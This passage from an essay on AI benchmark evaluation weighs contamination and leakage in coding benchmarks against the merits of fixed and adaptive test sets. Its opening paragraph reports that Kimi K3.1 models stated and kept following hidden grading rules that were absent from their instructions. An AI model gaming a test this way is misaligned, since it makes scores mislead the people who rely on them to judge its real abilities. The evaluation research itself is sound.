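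The same doubt applies to MaxxBench. Separate evidence suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned about hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks from another programming benchmark, it stated grading rules that were missing from its instructions, while its predecessor did so on one task. Schaeffer and Räuker had earlier found that Kimi K3.1 kept following such rules even after they edited a task to contradict the rules. But on MaxxBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro lost only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek's model, so much of the drop may come from harder tasks or from a weakness both models share.

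Other measurements are more reassuring. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. The success rate changed by 42.5 percent for models from 2023 but by only 5.2 percent for those from 2025, and stronger models lost less. The paper concludes that such benchmarks can still show real progress. This does not rule out heavy leakage in a few recent models, because the trend describes leading systems on one benchmark.

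Signs of memorisation also need to be compared with a baseline. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models identified the correct file paths for SWE-bench Verified tasks up to 76 percent of the time. They also did so up to 53 percent of the time on material from outside the benchmark, so they could often work out a path without having seen the task.

None of these new tasks is adversarial in the original sense, since nobody searched for versions that a particular model would fail. New tasks can reduce the effect of leakage, but making the test adversarial again requires searching for examples that the current model fails, as writers do on Dynabench.

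### The case for fixed sets

Fixed test sets take few resources to run and give every model the same items. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that public benchmarks let other researchers reproduce and check a result. Scores from an adaptive test are harder to compare because they also depend on the attacker's skill and persistence, and two models with the same score may have faced very different attackers.

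New test items also introduce new errors. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) says an audit had found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the solutions. When a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, was released, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, while similar models scored more than 70 percent on the older test. However, the new tasks were deliberately longer and harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after an audit estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken.

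Language models can easily write new items, but somebody still has to check them. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models design tests and found that tests with more invalid items tended to be worse at telling strong models from weak ones (a correlation of about −0.62).

A stored set is most useful for checking whether a known failure is still there. If a new version of a model fails a valid item from 2021, researchers do not need to search further to show that the weakness remains. Regular updates can keep some of these advantages while limiting leakage. SWE-bench-Live, described in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), automatically collects recent programming tasks. Researchers can rerun each release on several models, but the tasks do not adapt to the model under test.
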